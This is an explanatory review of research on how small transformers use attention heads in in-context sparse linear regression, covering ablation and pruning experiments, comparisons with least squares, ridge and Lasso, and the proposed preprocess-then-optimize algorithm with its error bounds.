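# How transformers use attention heads in in-context sparse regression: many in the first layer, mainly one afterwards

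## The regression task and the methods transformers are compared with

Transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models, process their input through a stack of layers, each with several attention heads working in parallel. Chen, Zhao and Zou, in *How Transformers Utilize Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Learning?*, trained small transformers to solve regression problems from examples in the prompt. They found that all the heads mattered in the first layer, but mainly one mattered in each later layer. They suggested that the first layer rescales the input features and the later layers run gradient descent on the rescaled features. The paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, after a workshop version at ICML the same year.

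In-context learning means solving a new task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. A language model does this when it correctly translates a new French word after receiving a few French words with their English translations. With real language, it is hard to tell whether the model learned the task from the prompt or had already encountered it in training. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* by training transformers from scratch on prompts made of numbers. One mathematical function generates all the labels in a prompt, and each new prompt uses a new function.

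### The task

Chen and colleagues chose sparse linear regression. An input $x$ is a vector of $d$ features that follows the Gaussian distribution $N(0, \Sigma)$, and its label is

$$y = \langle w^*, x \rangle + \xi, \qquad \xi \sim N(0, \sigma^2).$$

Here $\langle w^*, x \rangle$ is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its coefficient in $w^*$, and $\xi$ is noise. "Sparse" means at most $s$ of the $d$ coefficients are nonzero. The model gets no information about which ones.

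In the experiments $d = 16$, $s = 4$ and $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, so the features are independent and each has variance 1. For every prompt the experimenters drew 16 coefficients from a standard normal distribution, kept four at random and set the other twelve to zero. The noise level $\sigma$ ranged from 0 to 0.8. The prompt itself is a matrix with one column per position:

$$E = \begin{pmatrix} x_1 & x_2 & \cdots & x_n & x_{n+1} & \cdots & x_{n+q} \\ y_1 & y_2 & \cdots & y_n & 0 & \cdots & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

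The first $n$ columns are context examples, each an input with its label. The remaining $q$ columns are queries, whose labels the model must predict, with zeros as placeholders beneath them. Training prompts had 12 context examples and 4 queries; using several queries per prompt only saves computation. The order of the examples carries no information, so the models had no positional encodings, which normally mark each item's position in a sequence.

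### Excess risk

No predictor can anticipate the noise, so even the true coefficients leave an expected squared error of $\sigma^2$. Excess risk is the error beyond that:

$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}\,(\hat{y}_{n+1} - y_{n+1})^2 - \sigma^2.$$

When the predictor is linear with coefficients $w$, and the features are independent with variance 1, this equals $\|w - w^*\|^2$, the squared distance between the fitted and true coefficients.

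Always predicting zero amounts to $w = 0$, which has an excess risk of $\|w^*\|^2$. Four of the coefficients are standard normal, so each has an average square of 1, and the other twelve contribute nothing. Predicting zero therefore has an average excess risk of 4, which is a useful baseline. With no examples, it is also the best available prediction, since every coefficient is as likely to be negative as positive, so a model with an excess risk of 4 has gained nothing from its prompt. A model that reduces the excess risk to 1 has removed three quarters of the avoidable error.

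### Least squares, ridge, Lasso and gradient descent

Ordinary least squares (OLS) picks the $w$ that minimises $\sum_i (y_i - \langle w, x_i \rangle)^2$, with no penalty on the coefficients. With 12 examples and 16 coefficients, the minimiser is not unique. A four-dimensional space of directions is orthogonal to all twelve inputs, and moving $w$ along any of them leaves the fitted labels unchanged. A new query will almost always have some component in that space, so coefficient vectors that produce the same labels on the context examples can predict different labels for the query. Choosing between them requires a further assumption.

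The usual choice is the shortest $w$ that fits. Without noise, this recovers only the part of $w^*$ that lies in the span of the inputs (the set of all their weighted sums). With 12 random inputs in 16 dimensions, that part has on average 12/16 of the squared length of $w^*$. The missing quarter, out of a total squared length of 4, gives an excess risk of 1.

Ridge regression adds a penalty $\lambda \|w\|^2$ on the squared length of the coefficient vector. If all 16 coefficients were independent Gaussian draws with variance $\tau^2$, ridge with $\lambda = \sigma^2 / \tau^2$ would give the mean of $w^*$ given the examples, and no predictor would have a lower expected squared error. In the sparse task, though, twelve coefficients are exactly zero, and ridge can't exploit this because its penalty depends only on the length of $w$. That length stays the same under any rotation of the axes, whereas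 sparsity depends on the choice of axes. The ridge solution also lies in the span of the inputs, so with 12 examples its average excess risk is at least 1 whatever the value of $\lambda$.

Yet 12 examples are enough in principle. There are 1,820 ways to choose four features out of 16, and each choice gives twelve equations in four unknowns. Without noise, with probability one, only the true choice fits all twelve labels. Lasso looks for the sparse solution without trying every choice. Its penalty, $\alpha \sum_j |w_j|$, is proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. It pushes a coefficient toward zero equally hard however small the coefficient gets, so those that do little to improve the fit end up at exactly zero. Ridge's squared penalty pushes less as a coefficient approaches zero, so ridge shrinks coefficients but almost never eliminates one. Chen and colleagues tuned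 $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ separately, trying five values from 1 down to 0.0001 and keeping the value of each that gave the lowest risk.

Gradient descent is a procedure for reaching a solution step by step. It starts at $w^0 = 0$ and repeatedly moves against the slope of the squared error:

$$w^{\ell+1} = w^{\ell} + \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( y_i - \langle w^{\ell}, x_i \rangle \right) x_i,$$

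where $\eta$ is the step size. With a suitable step size and enough steps it arrives at the shortest OLS solution; stopped early, it behaves much like ridge. Every step adds a weighted sum of the inputs, so gradient descent on the raw features never leaves their span either, and the same floor of 1 applies.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Learn-to-Optimize Capabilities of Transformers in In-Context Sparse Recovery* that plain gradient descent is also a poor way to solve Lasso. The classical remedy follows each gradient step with soft thresholding, which moves every coefficient a fixed distance towards zero and sets to zero any that would cross it. This operation acts on each feature separately and lets the solution leave the span of the inputs.

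### Attention heads and linear attention

A transformer keeps one vector per position of the prompt, and each layer updates these vectors. In the models of Chen and colleagues a linear map first turns each 17-number column of $E$ into a vector of 256 numbers. With $H$ for the matrix of these vectors, an attention layer with $h$ heads computes

$$H + \mathrm{Concat}\left[ V_1\,\mathrm{softmax}(K_1^\top Q_1), \; \ldots, \; V_h\,\mathrm{softmax}(K_h^\top Q_h) \right].$$

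Each head computes its own $K_i$, $Q_i$ and $V_i$ by multiplying $H$ by learned weight matrices. (The attention literature calls the columns of $Q_i$ "queries", an unrelated use of the word.) The product $K_i^\top Q_i$ holds a score for every pair of positions. Softmax exponentiates the scores and rescales them so that, for each receiving position, they are positive and sum to 1. Multiplying by $V_i$ then gives each position a weighted average of vectors from across the prompt. In this architecture, only attention moves information between positions, so the labels of the context examples can't reach a query any other way. A small two-layer network, the MLP, then transforms each position separately.

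*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes heads as several simultaneous reads of the same context. For example, one head might match the query to similar inputs while another retrieves the corresponding labels. Their outputs sit in separate blocks, each $256/h$ numbers wide. A model with eight heads therefore has narrower heads than a model with one but the same number of parameters, so any advantage it has does not come from size. The separate blocks also let an experimenter switch off one head by setting its block to zero. The term $H$ at the front of the formula is the residual connection, which adds each layer's output to the existing vectors instead of replacing them. Switching off a head therefore leaves the results of earlier layers in place.

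Softmax makes attention hard to analyse mathematically. Linear attention omits it, so each head computes $V_i M K_i^\top Q_i$, where the matrix $M$ restricts the sum to the $n$ labelled examples. Scores can then be negative and need not sum to 1, and the output is a polynomial in the numbers of the prompt, which can be analysed with algebra. Chen and colleagues trained transformers with the usual softmax but proved their theorems about linear attention without MLPs. This substitution is still common in theoretical work; *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) adopts it for the same reason.

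### The gradient-descent account, and what it left open

Garg and colleagues showed in 2022 that trained transformers can exploit sparsity. They trained a model with 12 layers and 8 heads on a noise-free task with 20 features, of which 3 had nonzero coefficients. On a scale where predicting zero scores 1, its error was 0.58 after 5 examples and 0.09 after 10, against 0.62 and 0.08 for Lasso. Memorisation is not a plausible explanation, at least judging by their non-sparse version of the task. There the model was trained on 32 million coefficient vectors, and even the best match among them would have given an error of about 0.2, but the model's error was below 0.001 with 40 examples. Two methods with similar errors may still work quite differently inside, so the comparison with Lasso does not show what the transformer computes.

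A specific proposal came from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. They showed that one head of linear attention can perform one step of gradient descent, and the argument is short. Starting from $w = 0$, a single step gives $w^1 = \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_i y_i x_i$. The prediction for a query $x_q$ is then

$$\langle w^1, x_q \rangle = \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i \, \langle x_i, x_q \rangle.$$

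If a linear head's score between example $i$ and the query is $\langle x_i, x_q \rangle$ and its value for example $i$ is $y_i$, its output at the query is the same sum, up to a constant that the weights can absorb. Stacking $K$ such layers gives $K$ steps.

A construction like this shows only that suitable weights exist. Von Oswald and colleagues also trained a one-layer linear model, with 10 examples and 10 features. Its predictions nearly matched those of one well-tuned gradient step, and after a simple rescaling, averaging its weights with the hand-built ones did not increase the error. Deeper trained models did better than plain gradient descent. Their behaviour fitted a variant that also multiplies the inputs by $I - \gamma X X^\top$ between steps, where the columns of $X$ are the context inputs.

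*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023) proves that, for Gaussian inputs and coefficients, a single linear attention layer reaches its lowest training loss when it implements one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by a matrix. Training adapts this matrix to the typical spread of the inputs, and it stays the same for every prompt. For $L$ layers, the paper proves only that some points where the training loss is flat correspond to $L$ such steps, with no guarantee that training reaches those points. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) extends this account by deriving a similar correspondence for softmax attention when the prompt is long.

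Gradient descent needs only one head per layer, as von Oswald and colleagues remark, but it doesn't explain the sparse results. In the task of Garg and colleagues, 10 examples span half of the 20 dimensions, so gradient descent on the raw features can't get below an average error of 0.5 on their scale. Their transformer reached 0.09, so it must have been doing something else, at least in part. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) proves that a transformer with suitable weights can approximate Lasso in context, which would be good enough, but again the proof doesn't show that training finds those weights.

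The benefit of extra heads is fairly well understood for ordinary, non-sparse regression. He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, trained single layers of softmax attention and found that with two or more heads, some take positive weights and others negative ones. Their combined output is closer to a gradient step than the output of one softmax head, and the error is lower. Cui, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Superiority of Multi-Head Attention*, also found an advantage for multiple heads. The second head compensates for a shortcoming of softmax in this setting, but He and colleagues report that adding more heads does not improve performance further. Sparse regression is different, because even perfect gradient steps on the raw features fall well short of Lasso. Chen and colleagues studied what several heads add in sparse regression, and in which layers.

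## Experiments that remove heads from trained transformers

### The trained models

Chen and colleagues trained encoder-only transformers, in which every position can attend to every other. They trained 80 models, one for each combination of 1, 2, 4 or 8 heads per layer, 3 to 6 layers, and noise levels of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. Each model trained for 320,000 updates on batches of 64 prompts, or about 20 million prompts, which took around two hours on one consumer graphics card.

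The heads in a layer share its width, so a single head is 256 numbers wide, while each of eight heads is 32 wide. The narrower heads are probably not a handicap in the first layer, because a column of the prompt contains only 17 numbers, which fit in a single narrow head. A first layer with eight heads can therefore weight the examples in eight different ways instead of one, and loses little by having narrower heads.

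Every run used the same random seed, so no model had easier training data or test prompts than another. But each setting was run only once, so it is hard to know how much a model would change if it started from different random weights. The plots have no error bars, and in the checklist that NeurIPS requires, Chen and colleagues answered that average results were enough to support their theory. They had not released their code when the paper appeared. The main patterns did recur across depths and noise levels, which is somewhat reassuring, though less so than repeated runs with different seeds would be.

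### Error and the number of heads

Chen and colleagues first compared the models' excess risk on prompts of different lengths, up to about 25 examples. In most settings, the one-head models had higher excess risk than those with four or eight heads. In the four-layer case they highlight, with $\sigma = 0.1$, the error fell as the number of heads rose. The transformers also did better than OLS and ridge when given only a few examples.

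The comparison with OLS means more at some prompt lengths than at others. With $n$ examples, where $n$ is below 15, the shortest OLS solution has an expected excess risk of

$$4\left(1 - \frac{n}{16}\right) + \frac{\sigma^2 n}{15 - n}.$$

The first term comes from the part of $w^*$ outside the span of the inputs, and the second from fitting the noise. At $\sigma = 0.1$ the total is about 2.8 with 5 examples and 1.5 with 10. Close to 16 examples, OLS amplifies noise so much that its expected error is infinite, and almost any method beats it. With 25 examples the expected excess risk is about 0.02, which leaves very little room for improvement.

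Ridge is a more useful comparison for short prompts because its penalty controls the noise. Ridge's error still can't fall below the first term, which is 1.5 with 10 examples, so a transformer that clearly beats ridge is probably exploiting sparsity, as Lasso does. Chen and colleagues include Lasso in the same plots, but they claim an advantage only over OLS and ridge, so their results give no reason to think the transformers improve on Lasso.

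These comparisons show that extra heads helped, but not in which layers, because a model with eight heads has eight in every layer. To find out, Chen and colleagues removed heads one at a time.

### Switching off one head at a time

Where a head attends is a poor guide to whether the model needs it. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) reports an example from TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. Two heads in its first layer had similarly concentrated attention, but removing one had a large effect and removing the other had almost none. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes a shift in the field from visualising heads to intervening on them, since only an intervention can establish cause and effect.

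The procedure of Chen and colleagues is simple:

1. Run the trained model on 8,192 test prompts, each with 10 context examples and one query, and measure the excess risk.
2. Set the output of head $j$ in layer $i$ to zero, leave the rest of the model alone, and measure the excess risk again. The rise is $\Delta\mathcal{E}_{i,j}$.
3. Divide that rise by the sum of the rises for all $h$ heads in the same layer:

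$$W_{i,j} = \frac{\Delta\mathcal{E}_{i,j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{h} \Delta\mathcal{E}_{i,k}}.$$

The result is each head's share of its layer's total. If removing the four heads of a layer one by one raised the risk by 1.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, their shares would be 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Equal shares would be 0.25 with four heads and 0.125 with eight.

In most settings the first-layer heads had nearly equal shares. In each later layer, one head had a much larger share than the others. The colour scales of the published heat maps reach about 0.45 to 0.6 for models with four heads and 0.6 to 0.7 for models with eight. These limits suggest that the leading head's largest share was roughly twice an equal share in the four-head models and five times an equal share in the eight-head models.

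These are the highest values in each model, so the leading head in some later layers may have had a smaller share. Even where the leading head's share was highest, the other heads together accounted for 30 to 55 per cent of the layer's total. In one of the four-head models, every head in every layer had a share above 0.1. "One head" in the later layers therefore means that one head dominates while others still contribute.

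### How far the shares can be trusted

The published shares are averages over the five noise levels. Head numbers are arbitrary, so head 2 in one model might have the same function as head 4 in another, and averaging by head number would understate any one head's dominance. Chen and colleagues therefore sorted the shares within each layer before averaging. This is sensible, but it inflates the top share. Suppose the four heads of a layer had shares of 0.22, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.28 in every model, but in a different order each time. Averaging by head number would give about 0.25 for all four, while sorting first would give a top share of 0.28.

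If a layer's total were divided among its heads at random, with every division equally likely, the largest share would average 0.52 with four heads and 0.34 with eight. By that standard, a leading share of 0.45 to 0.6 in a four-head model is unremarkable, and the evenness of the first layer is more surprising. A leading share of 0.6 or 0.7 among eight heads is well above that average. Trained heads have no particular reason to follow this random model, but it shows that comparing the leading share with an equal share is a lenient test of dominance.

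Sorting inflates the top share in the first layer as well, so it can't easily explain the contrast between the first layer and the later ones. It could do so only if the later layers' totals were so small that minor random differences produced large differences in share. The heat maps don't show whether the totals were that small, because each head's increase in risk is divided by the layer's total. Increases of 0.012, 0.004, 0.002 and 0.002 would give exactly the same shares as increases a hundred times larger. Equal shares in the first layer also don't show that every head there is important, since four heads that hardly matter could have equal shares. The raw increases in risk would show how much the heads in each layer matter, but Chen and colleagues published only the shares.

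Setting a head's output to zero can also exaggerate its importance. Some heads add roughly the same vector whatever the prompt contains, and later layers depend on that constant, so removing it can greatly reduce accuracy even though the head carries no information about the task. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) describes a first-layer head in another small transformer whose weights fit this description. The usual remedy is to replace the head's output with its average over many prompts, which preserves the constant. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) compares how far the two methods push parts of a network from their normal activity, and cites earlier evidence that the choice of method changes which parts seem important. Chen and colleagues used only zeros, so some of the apparent importance of their first-layer heads could come from such constants.

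Redundancy causes the opposite error. If two heads do the same job, removing either one may have little effect because the other compensates. Both then get small shares, and a third head can seem to dominate the layer. The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how the language model GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right person's name. Removing all the heads that mainly supplied the name weakened the model's preference for the right answer by only 5 per cent, because backup heads compensated. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found that the direct contribution of one backup head in the same model rose from 0.07 to 0.21 once the main heads were removed.

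This kind of compensation is common in language models. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) removed heads one at a time from Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, and found partial compensation for many heads in the later layers. It is unclear whether small regression models behave the same way. *Interpretability in the Wild* suggests that the cause may be dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, and Chen and colleagues don't mention whether they used it. An experimenter has to remove several heads together to rule out compensation by other heads.

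### Pruning the later layers

Chen and colleagues removed several heads together, but retrained the models before measuring the effect. They kept every head in the first layer. In each later layer, they kept only the head with the largest share and set the others to zero. For a model with six layers and eight heads per layer, this removes 35 of the 48 heads. They then trained the pruned model for another 60,000 steps, a little under a fifth of the original training.

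The experiments compare models layer by layer using linear probes, which are linear predictors of the label from the vector at some point inside the model. If a probe does well after layer 2, the information needed for a good prediction is already present there in an easily readable form. A probe on the input can do no better than predict zero, so its excess risk should be about 4, and any improvement after that comes from the transformer's layers.

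In almost all settings, the pruned models closely matched the originals at every layer. This held for models with four or eight heads, at all four depths and all five noise levels. The one-head models gave clearly different results and did worse than the pruned ones.

Chen and colleagues attribute that gap to the first layer, since the pruned model and the one-head model both have a single working head in every later layer. Those later heads are 32 or 64 numbers wide in a pruned model and 256 in a one-head model, but this difference favours the one-head model and so makes the result more convincing. The pruned models may have benefited from extra training, and from later layers that started with weights learned alongside several other heads. Extra training can't be the whole explanation, since even without it, the unpruned models with four or eight heads usually beat the one-head models.

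The pruning result is therefore fairly strong evidence that several heads in the first layer and one in each later layer can do as well as the full model. It is much weaker evidence of how the original model worked, because the remaining heads and the MLPs could have taken over whatever the missing heads used to do during the 60,000 steps of retraining. Measuring the error after pruning but before retraining would have tested the original model directly, but Chen and colleagues don't report this error.

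Two versions of the paper's abstract describe the finding differently. Chen and colleagues write on the conference website that a single head is usually "sufficient" in the later layers, but in the published proceedings that one head is "dominantly utilized". The pruning experiment supports the first wording, while the second depends on the ablation shares and shares their difficulties.

A further test would have been to prune the first layer to one head, keep all the heads in the later layers, and retrain for the same 60,000 steps. If the error stayed high, that would be good evidence that the first layer in particular needs several heads. If the model recovered, the first-layer heads would be as replaceable as the later ones. The one-head models are the nearest available substitute, but they have only one head in every layer, so comparisons with them isolate the first layer's effect less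 cleanly.

### Other architectures and other data

Most language models are decoder-only, meaning that each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. Chen and colleagues trained decoder-only models with eight heads and four, five or six layers. Inputs and labels alternated in the prompt, as in Garg and colleagues' experiments. Each prompt had 24 examples, and the training loss counted predictions from the eighth example onwards. Ablation with 10 context examples gave a pattern similar to the encoder-only models', with leading shares of up to about 0.6 or 0.7.

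Decoder-only models with fewer heads or layers never learned the task, even after careful tuning. Chen and colleagues suggest that these models must also learn how the items in the prompt relate to one another before they can solve the regression. Because the smaller models failed, there is no range of successful decoder-only models in which to compare error across different numbers of heads.

The prompt format also makes the results harder to interpret. In the encoder-only models, each input shares a column with its label. In the decoder-only models, they are at separate positions, so the first layer cannot directly multiply each input by its own label and average the results over the examples, as it has to do in the explanation Chen and colleagues propose. They take the similar ablation pattern as a sign that their explanation may extend to decoder-only models. However, if the first layer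 in those models is mainly matching inputs with labels, a different computation can produce the same pattern, which makes it weaker evidence for any particular explanation.

Another set of experiments used correlated features with covariance $\Sigma = I + \zeta S$, where $S$ is a matrix of ones and $\zeta$ was 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4. The correlation between any two features is $\zeta / (1 + \zeta)$, so it never exceeded 0.29. Chen and colleagues report patterns similar to those with independent features. But the size of the leading share varied considerably. The maximum of the colour scales ranges from about 0.35 to 0.7, and a share of 0.35 is no higher than a random split would give. These experiments cover only mild correlation, in models with three or four layers.

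The most informative control removed the sparsity by setting $s = d = 16$, so that every coefficient can be nonzero and the task becomes ordinary linear regression. Chen and colleagues then found no clear difference in error between models with 1, 2, 4 and 8 heads, so the benefit of extra heads in the main experiments seems to depend on sparsity. The single-layer models of He and colleagues did benefit from a second head in non-sparse regression, but deeper models with MLPs may have other ways to compensate for the shortcomings of softmax.

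For this control, Chen and colleagues published only the error curves, not the ablation shares. If the non-sparse models also had even shares in the first layer and a dominant head in each later layer, the pattern would be a general feature of how these transformers train, so it would not be evidence that the first layer handles sparsity.

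## The proposed algorithm and what is proved about it

If extra heads help only when the task is sparse, the first layer may identify which features matter. Chen and colleagues turned this idea into an explicit algorithm called preprocess-then-optimize.

Someone who knew which $s$ features had nonzero coefficients could delete all the others and fit the rest by least squares. The model doesn't know, so the algorithm shrinks features instead of deleting them, using only the prompt:

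1. For each feature $j$, compute its correlation weight, the average product of the feature and the label over the context examples: $\hat r_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n x_{ij}\,y_i$.
2. Multiply feature $j$ by $\hat r_j$ in every context example and every query. In matrix form, $\tilde x = \hat R x$, where $\hat R$ is the diagonal matrix of the weights.
3. Run gradient descent from zero on the reweighted examples $(\tilde x_i, y_i)$, and apply the resulting coefficients to the reweighted query.

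The weights carry information about relevance because the label is itself a sum of features. When the features are independent with mean zero, the products of different features average out, and so does the noise:

$$\mathbb{E}[x_j y] = \sum_k w^*_k\,\mathbb{E}[x_j x_k] + \mathbb{E}[x_j \xi] = w^*_j\,\mathbb{E}[x_j^2].$$

The weight of an irrelevant feature therefore tends to zero as the number of examples grows. However, an irrelevant feature that is correlated with a relevant one can keep a sizeable weight.

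The weights are imprecise when there are few examples. For independent features of variance 1, an irrelevant feature's weight has variance $(\|w^*\|^2 + \sigma^2)/n$. In the noise-free version of the experimental task, the standard deviation is about 0.63 with 10 examples and 0.06 with 1,000. The relevant coefficients are only about 1 in size, so in a prompt with 10 examples several irrelevant features will get substantial weights by chance.

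### Building the algorithm from attention heads

Chen and colleagues prove that a transformer with linear attention can run this algorithm, using $d$ heads in the first layer and one in each later layer. An embedding first copies the prompt into $d$ blocks of three rows. Block $j$ holds feature $j$, the label and a row of zeros. Head $j$ works only on block $j$, with the label (divided by $n$) as its key and feature $j$ as both its value and its query. Its output at position $p$ is

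$$\sum_{i=1}^n \underbrace{x_{ij}}_{\text{value}}\;\underbrace{\frac{y_i}{n}}_{\text{key}}\;\underbrace{x_{pj}}_{\text{query}} = \hat r_j\, x_{pj}.$$

The sum over examples is the same for every $p$, so the output at each position is that position's feature $j$ multiplied by the shared weight $\hat r_j$. The output goes into the row of zeros, so the residual connection adds nothing to it. A final linear map collects the $d$ reweighted features and the label.

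In the later layers, the single head uses the reweighted features as keys and queries, and the label row times $-\eta/n$ as values. Each layer then changes the label entry at position $p$ by

$$-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,\langle \tilde x_i, \tilde x_p\rangle,$$

where $y_i$ stands for the current label entry of example $i$. After one layer, the entries at the context examples hold the original labels minus the current predictions, and the next gradient step needs exactly these residuals. The entry at the query starts at zero and accumulates the prediction with its sign reversed, which the output layer can correct. This part of the proof relies on a lemma by Ahn and colleagues. Running $t$ gradient steps takes $t+1$ layers in total.

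Chen and colleagues don't prove that the first layer needs several heads, but there is a short argument for this with linear attention. At a position with vector $z$, a single linear head outputs $A S B z$, where $A$ and $B$ are learned matrices and $S = \sum_i z_i z_i^\top$ is the second-moment matrix of the context. The entries of $S$ include the correlation weights (times $n$) and the sum of the squared labels.

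Suppose there are only two features, and one head has to output $(\hat r_1 x_1, \hat r_2 x_2)$ for every prompt. Let $a_1, a_2, a_y$ be the columns of $A$ that multiply the feature and label rows of $S$, and let $b_1, b_2, b_y$ be the corresponding rows of $B$, restricted to the two features. Since the output is linear in $S$, the contribution of each entry must be right on its own. Up to a constant factor, this requires

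$$a_y b_y = 0, \qquad a_1 b_y + a_y b_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad a_2 b_y + a_y b_2 = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The equation on the left keeps the squared labels out of the output, which requires $a_y$ or $b_y$ to be zero. If $a_y = 0$, the other two equations require $b_y$ to point along feature 1 and also along feature 2, which is impossible. If $b_y = 0$, the same problem arises for $a_y$. Making the head wider doesn't help. The same rank argument for several heads shows that reweighting $d$ features exactly takes at least $d$ heads, so the construction uses as few as possible. This limit applies to exact reweighting in one layer of linear attention; with softmax, MLPs or an approximate solution, fewer heads might be enough.

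### Gradient descent with step sizes set by the context

The algorithm is easier to compare with plain gradient descent when written in terms of the original features. Chen and colleagues don't give this form, but it follows directly from theirs. If $\tilde w_t$ are the coefficients on the reweighted features after $t$ steps, the prediction is $\langle \tilde w_t, \hat R x\rangle = \langle \beta_t, x\rangle$ with $\beta_t = \hat R \tilde w_t$. Multiplying the gradient step for $\tilde w_t$ by $\hat R$ gives

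$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t - \eta\,\hat R^2\,\nabla L(\beta_t), \qquad L(\beta) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i - \langle \beta, x_i\rangle)^2.$$

This is gradient descent on the original data, except that feature $j$ has its own step size, $\eta\,\hat r_j^2$. The sign of a weight makes no difference, because only its square appears.

At $\beta = 0$ the gradient is minus the vector of correlation weights, so a plain first step moves each coefficient by $\eta\,\hat r_j$ and a reweighted one moves it by $\eta\,\hat r_j^3$. With four features and $\eta = 1$, the first steps might be:

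| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation weight | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Plain first step | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reweighted first step | 0.729 | 0.027 | −0.001 | 0.001 |

The ratio between the weights of the first two features rises from 3:1 to 27:1, while the weights of features 3 and 4 hardly change. If the weights of features 3 and 4 are due to chance, the algorithm has avoided fitting noise.

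Reweighting also removes the lower limit on the error of plain gradient descent when there are fewer examples than features, because multiplying by $\hat R^2$ generally takes a step outside the span of the inputs. With enough steps, the algorithm reaches the coefficients with the smallest $\sum_j \beta_j^2/\hat r_j^2$ among those that fit the examples. In the example above, a coefficient on feature 3 adds 81 times as much to this sum as an equal one on feature 1. The penalty is still squared, as in ridge, so the solution is rarely exactly sparse.

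Ahn and colleagues also found that the best two-layer linear transformer of a restricted form uses a separate step size for each feature, but these step sizes don't change after training. They can't single out the relevant features here, because each prompt has a new random set of relevant features. The algorithm instead computes new correlation weights for every prompt.

The disadvantage is that a real but weak feature also gets a small step size. Suppose there are so many examples that the features are effectively uncorrelated and noise is negligible. With $\eta = 1$, plain gradient descent then finds every coefficient in one step. The reweighted version leaves a fraction $(1 - \hat r_j^2)^t$ of coefficient $j$ unlearned after $t$ steps, so learning 90 per cent of a coefficient takes 2 steps if the coefficient is 0.9, 25 if it is 0.3 and 230 if it is 0.1. A larger $\eta$ would speed this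 up, but if $\eta$ is too large, the steps for the strongest feature overshoot and diverge.

### The main theorem

The strongest theoretical result of Chen and colleagues is Theorem 5.3 in the conference proceedings, or 6.3 in the preprint. It assumes independent features with variance 1 and exactly $s$ relevant features, chosen at random. Each relevant coefficient is $+1/\sqrt{s}$ or $-1/\sqrt{s}$ with equal probability, so always predicting zero has an excess risk of 1. The number of examples must be at least of order $t^2 s^3 d^{2/3}$. For a suitable step size and number of steps, the excess risk of preprocess-then-optimize then satisfies

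$$\mathcal{E} \lesssim \sigma^2 \log^2\!\left(\frac{ns}{\sigma^2}\right)\log^2\!\left(\frac{d}{\delta}\right)\left(\frac{s}{n} + \frac{d s^2}{n^2}\right)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\lesssim$ hides a constant factor. For OLS, ridge and plain gradient descent, the theorem gives a lower bound of order $\sigma^2 d/n$ when $n$ is sufficiently above $d$. With many examples, the comparison is thus between $s/n$ and $d/n$: the error grows with the number of relevant features instead of the number of all features. When $d$ is sufficiently above $n$, the lower bound is of order $1 - n/d + \sigma^2 n/d$, in which $1 - n/d$ is the part of $w^*$ outside the span of the inputs.

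The proof of the upper bound splits the excess risk into bias and variance. The bias comes from the part of the true coefficients that gradient descent has not yet learned, and the variance comes from the noise it has fitted. More gradient descent steps reduce the bias but increase the variance.

The relevant weights are close to $\pm 1/\sqrt{s}$, so the relevant features have step sizes of about $\eta/s$. Chen and colleagues bound the bias by $s(1 - \eta/2s)^{2t}$, which falls below $\sigma^2/n$ once $\eta t$ reaches about $s\log(ns/\sigma^2)$. The factor of $s$ comes from the small step sizes, and it would be larger if some coefficients were much weaker than others. The theorem excludes that case by assuming they all have the same size.

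Up to logarithmic factors, the variance is at most $\eta t$ times $\sigma^2/n + \sigma^2 ds/n^2$. The relevant features contribute $\sigma^2/n$, because their squared weights sum to about 1. The chance weights of all $d$ features contribute the rest. Each feature has noise of about $\sigma^2/n$, multiplied by a squared chance weight that the proof bounds by $s/n$. Multiplying by $\eta t$, which is about $s$, gives the $s/n + ds^2/n^2$ in the theorem.

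Chen and colleagues also prove two theorems for more general features. One gives an upper bound on the error of preprocess-then-optimize, and the other gives one for plain gradient descent. The first bound is lower when few features are relevant, but this can't establish that preprocess-then-optimize is better, because plain gradient descent might do much better than its bound. For example, with $d = 1{,}000$, $n = 10^7$ and $\sigma = 1$, the bound for gradient descent is of order $\sqrt{d/n} = 0.01$ even without its logarithms, whereas gradient descent run to convergence has an error of about $d/n = 0.0001$. Chen and colleagues themselves call the comparison of the two bounds "rough". Cui and colleagues make a similar point about earlier theory, which mostly proved upper bounds, and compare exact errors instead. The main theorem avoids the problem by comparing an upper bound for the new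 method with lower bounds for the others.

### Lasso and the fine print

Lasso achieves an excess risk of order $s/n$ in the same setting, up to logarithmic factors. Chen and colleagues concede that their method matches Lasso when $d$ is below $n$ but does worse when $d$ is above $n$. But transformers can also solve Lasso problems in context. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer with $K$ layers can do so with a convergence rate linear in $K$, which standard gradient descent can't achieve.

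The paper is inconsistent about when the method matches Lasso's rate. The theorem and its proof have $ds^2/n^2$, which requires $n$ to reach $ds$, but the discussion that follows uses $ds/n^2$, which only requires $n$ to reach $d$.

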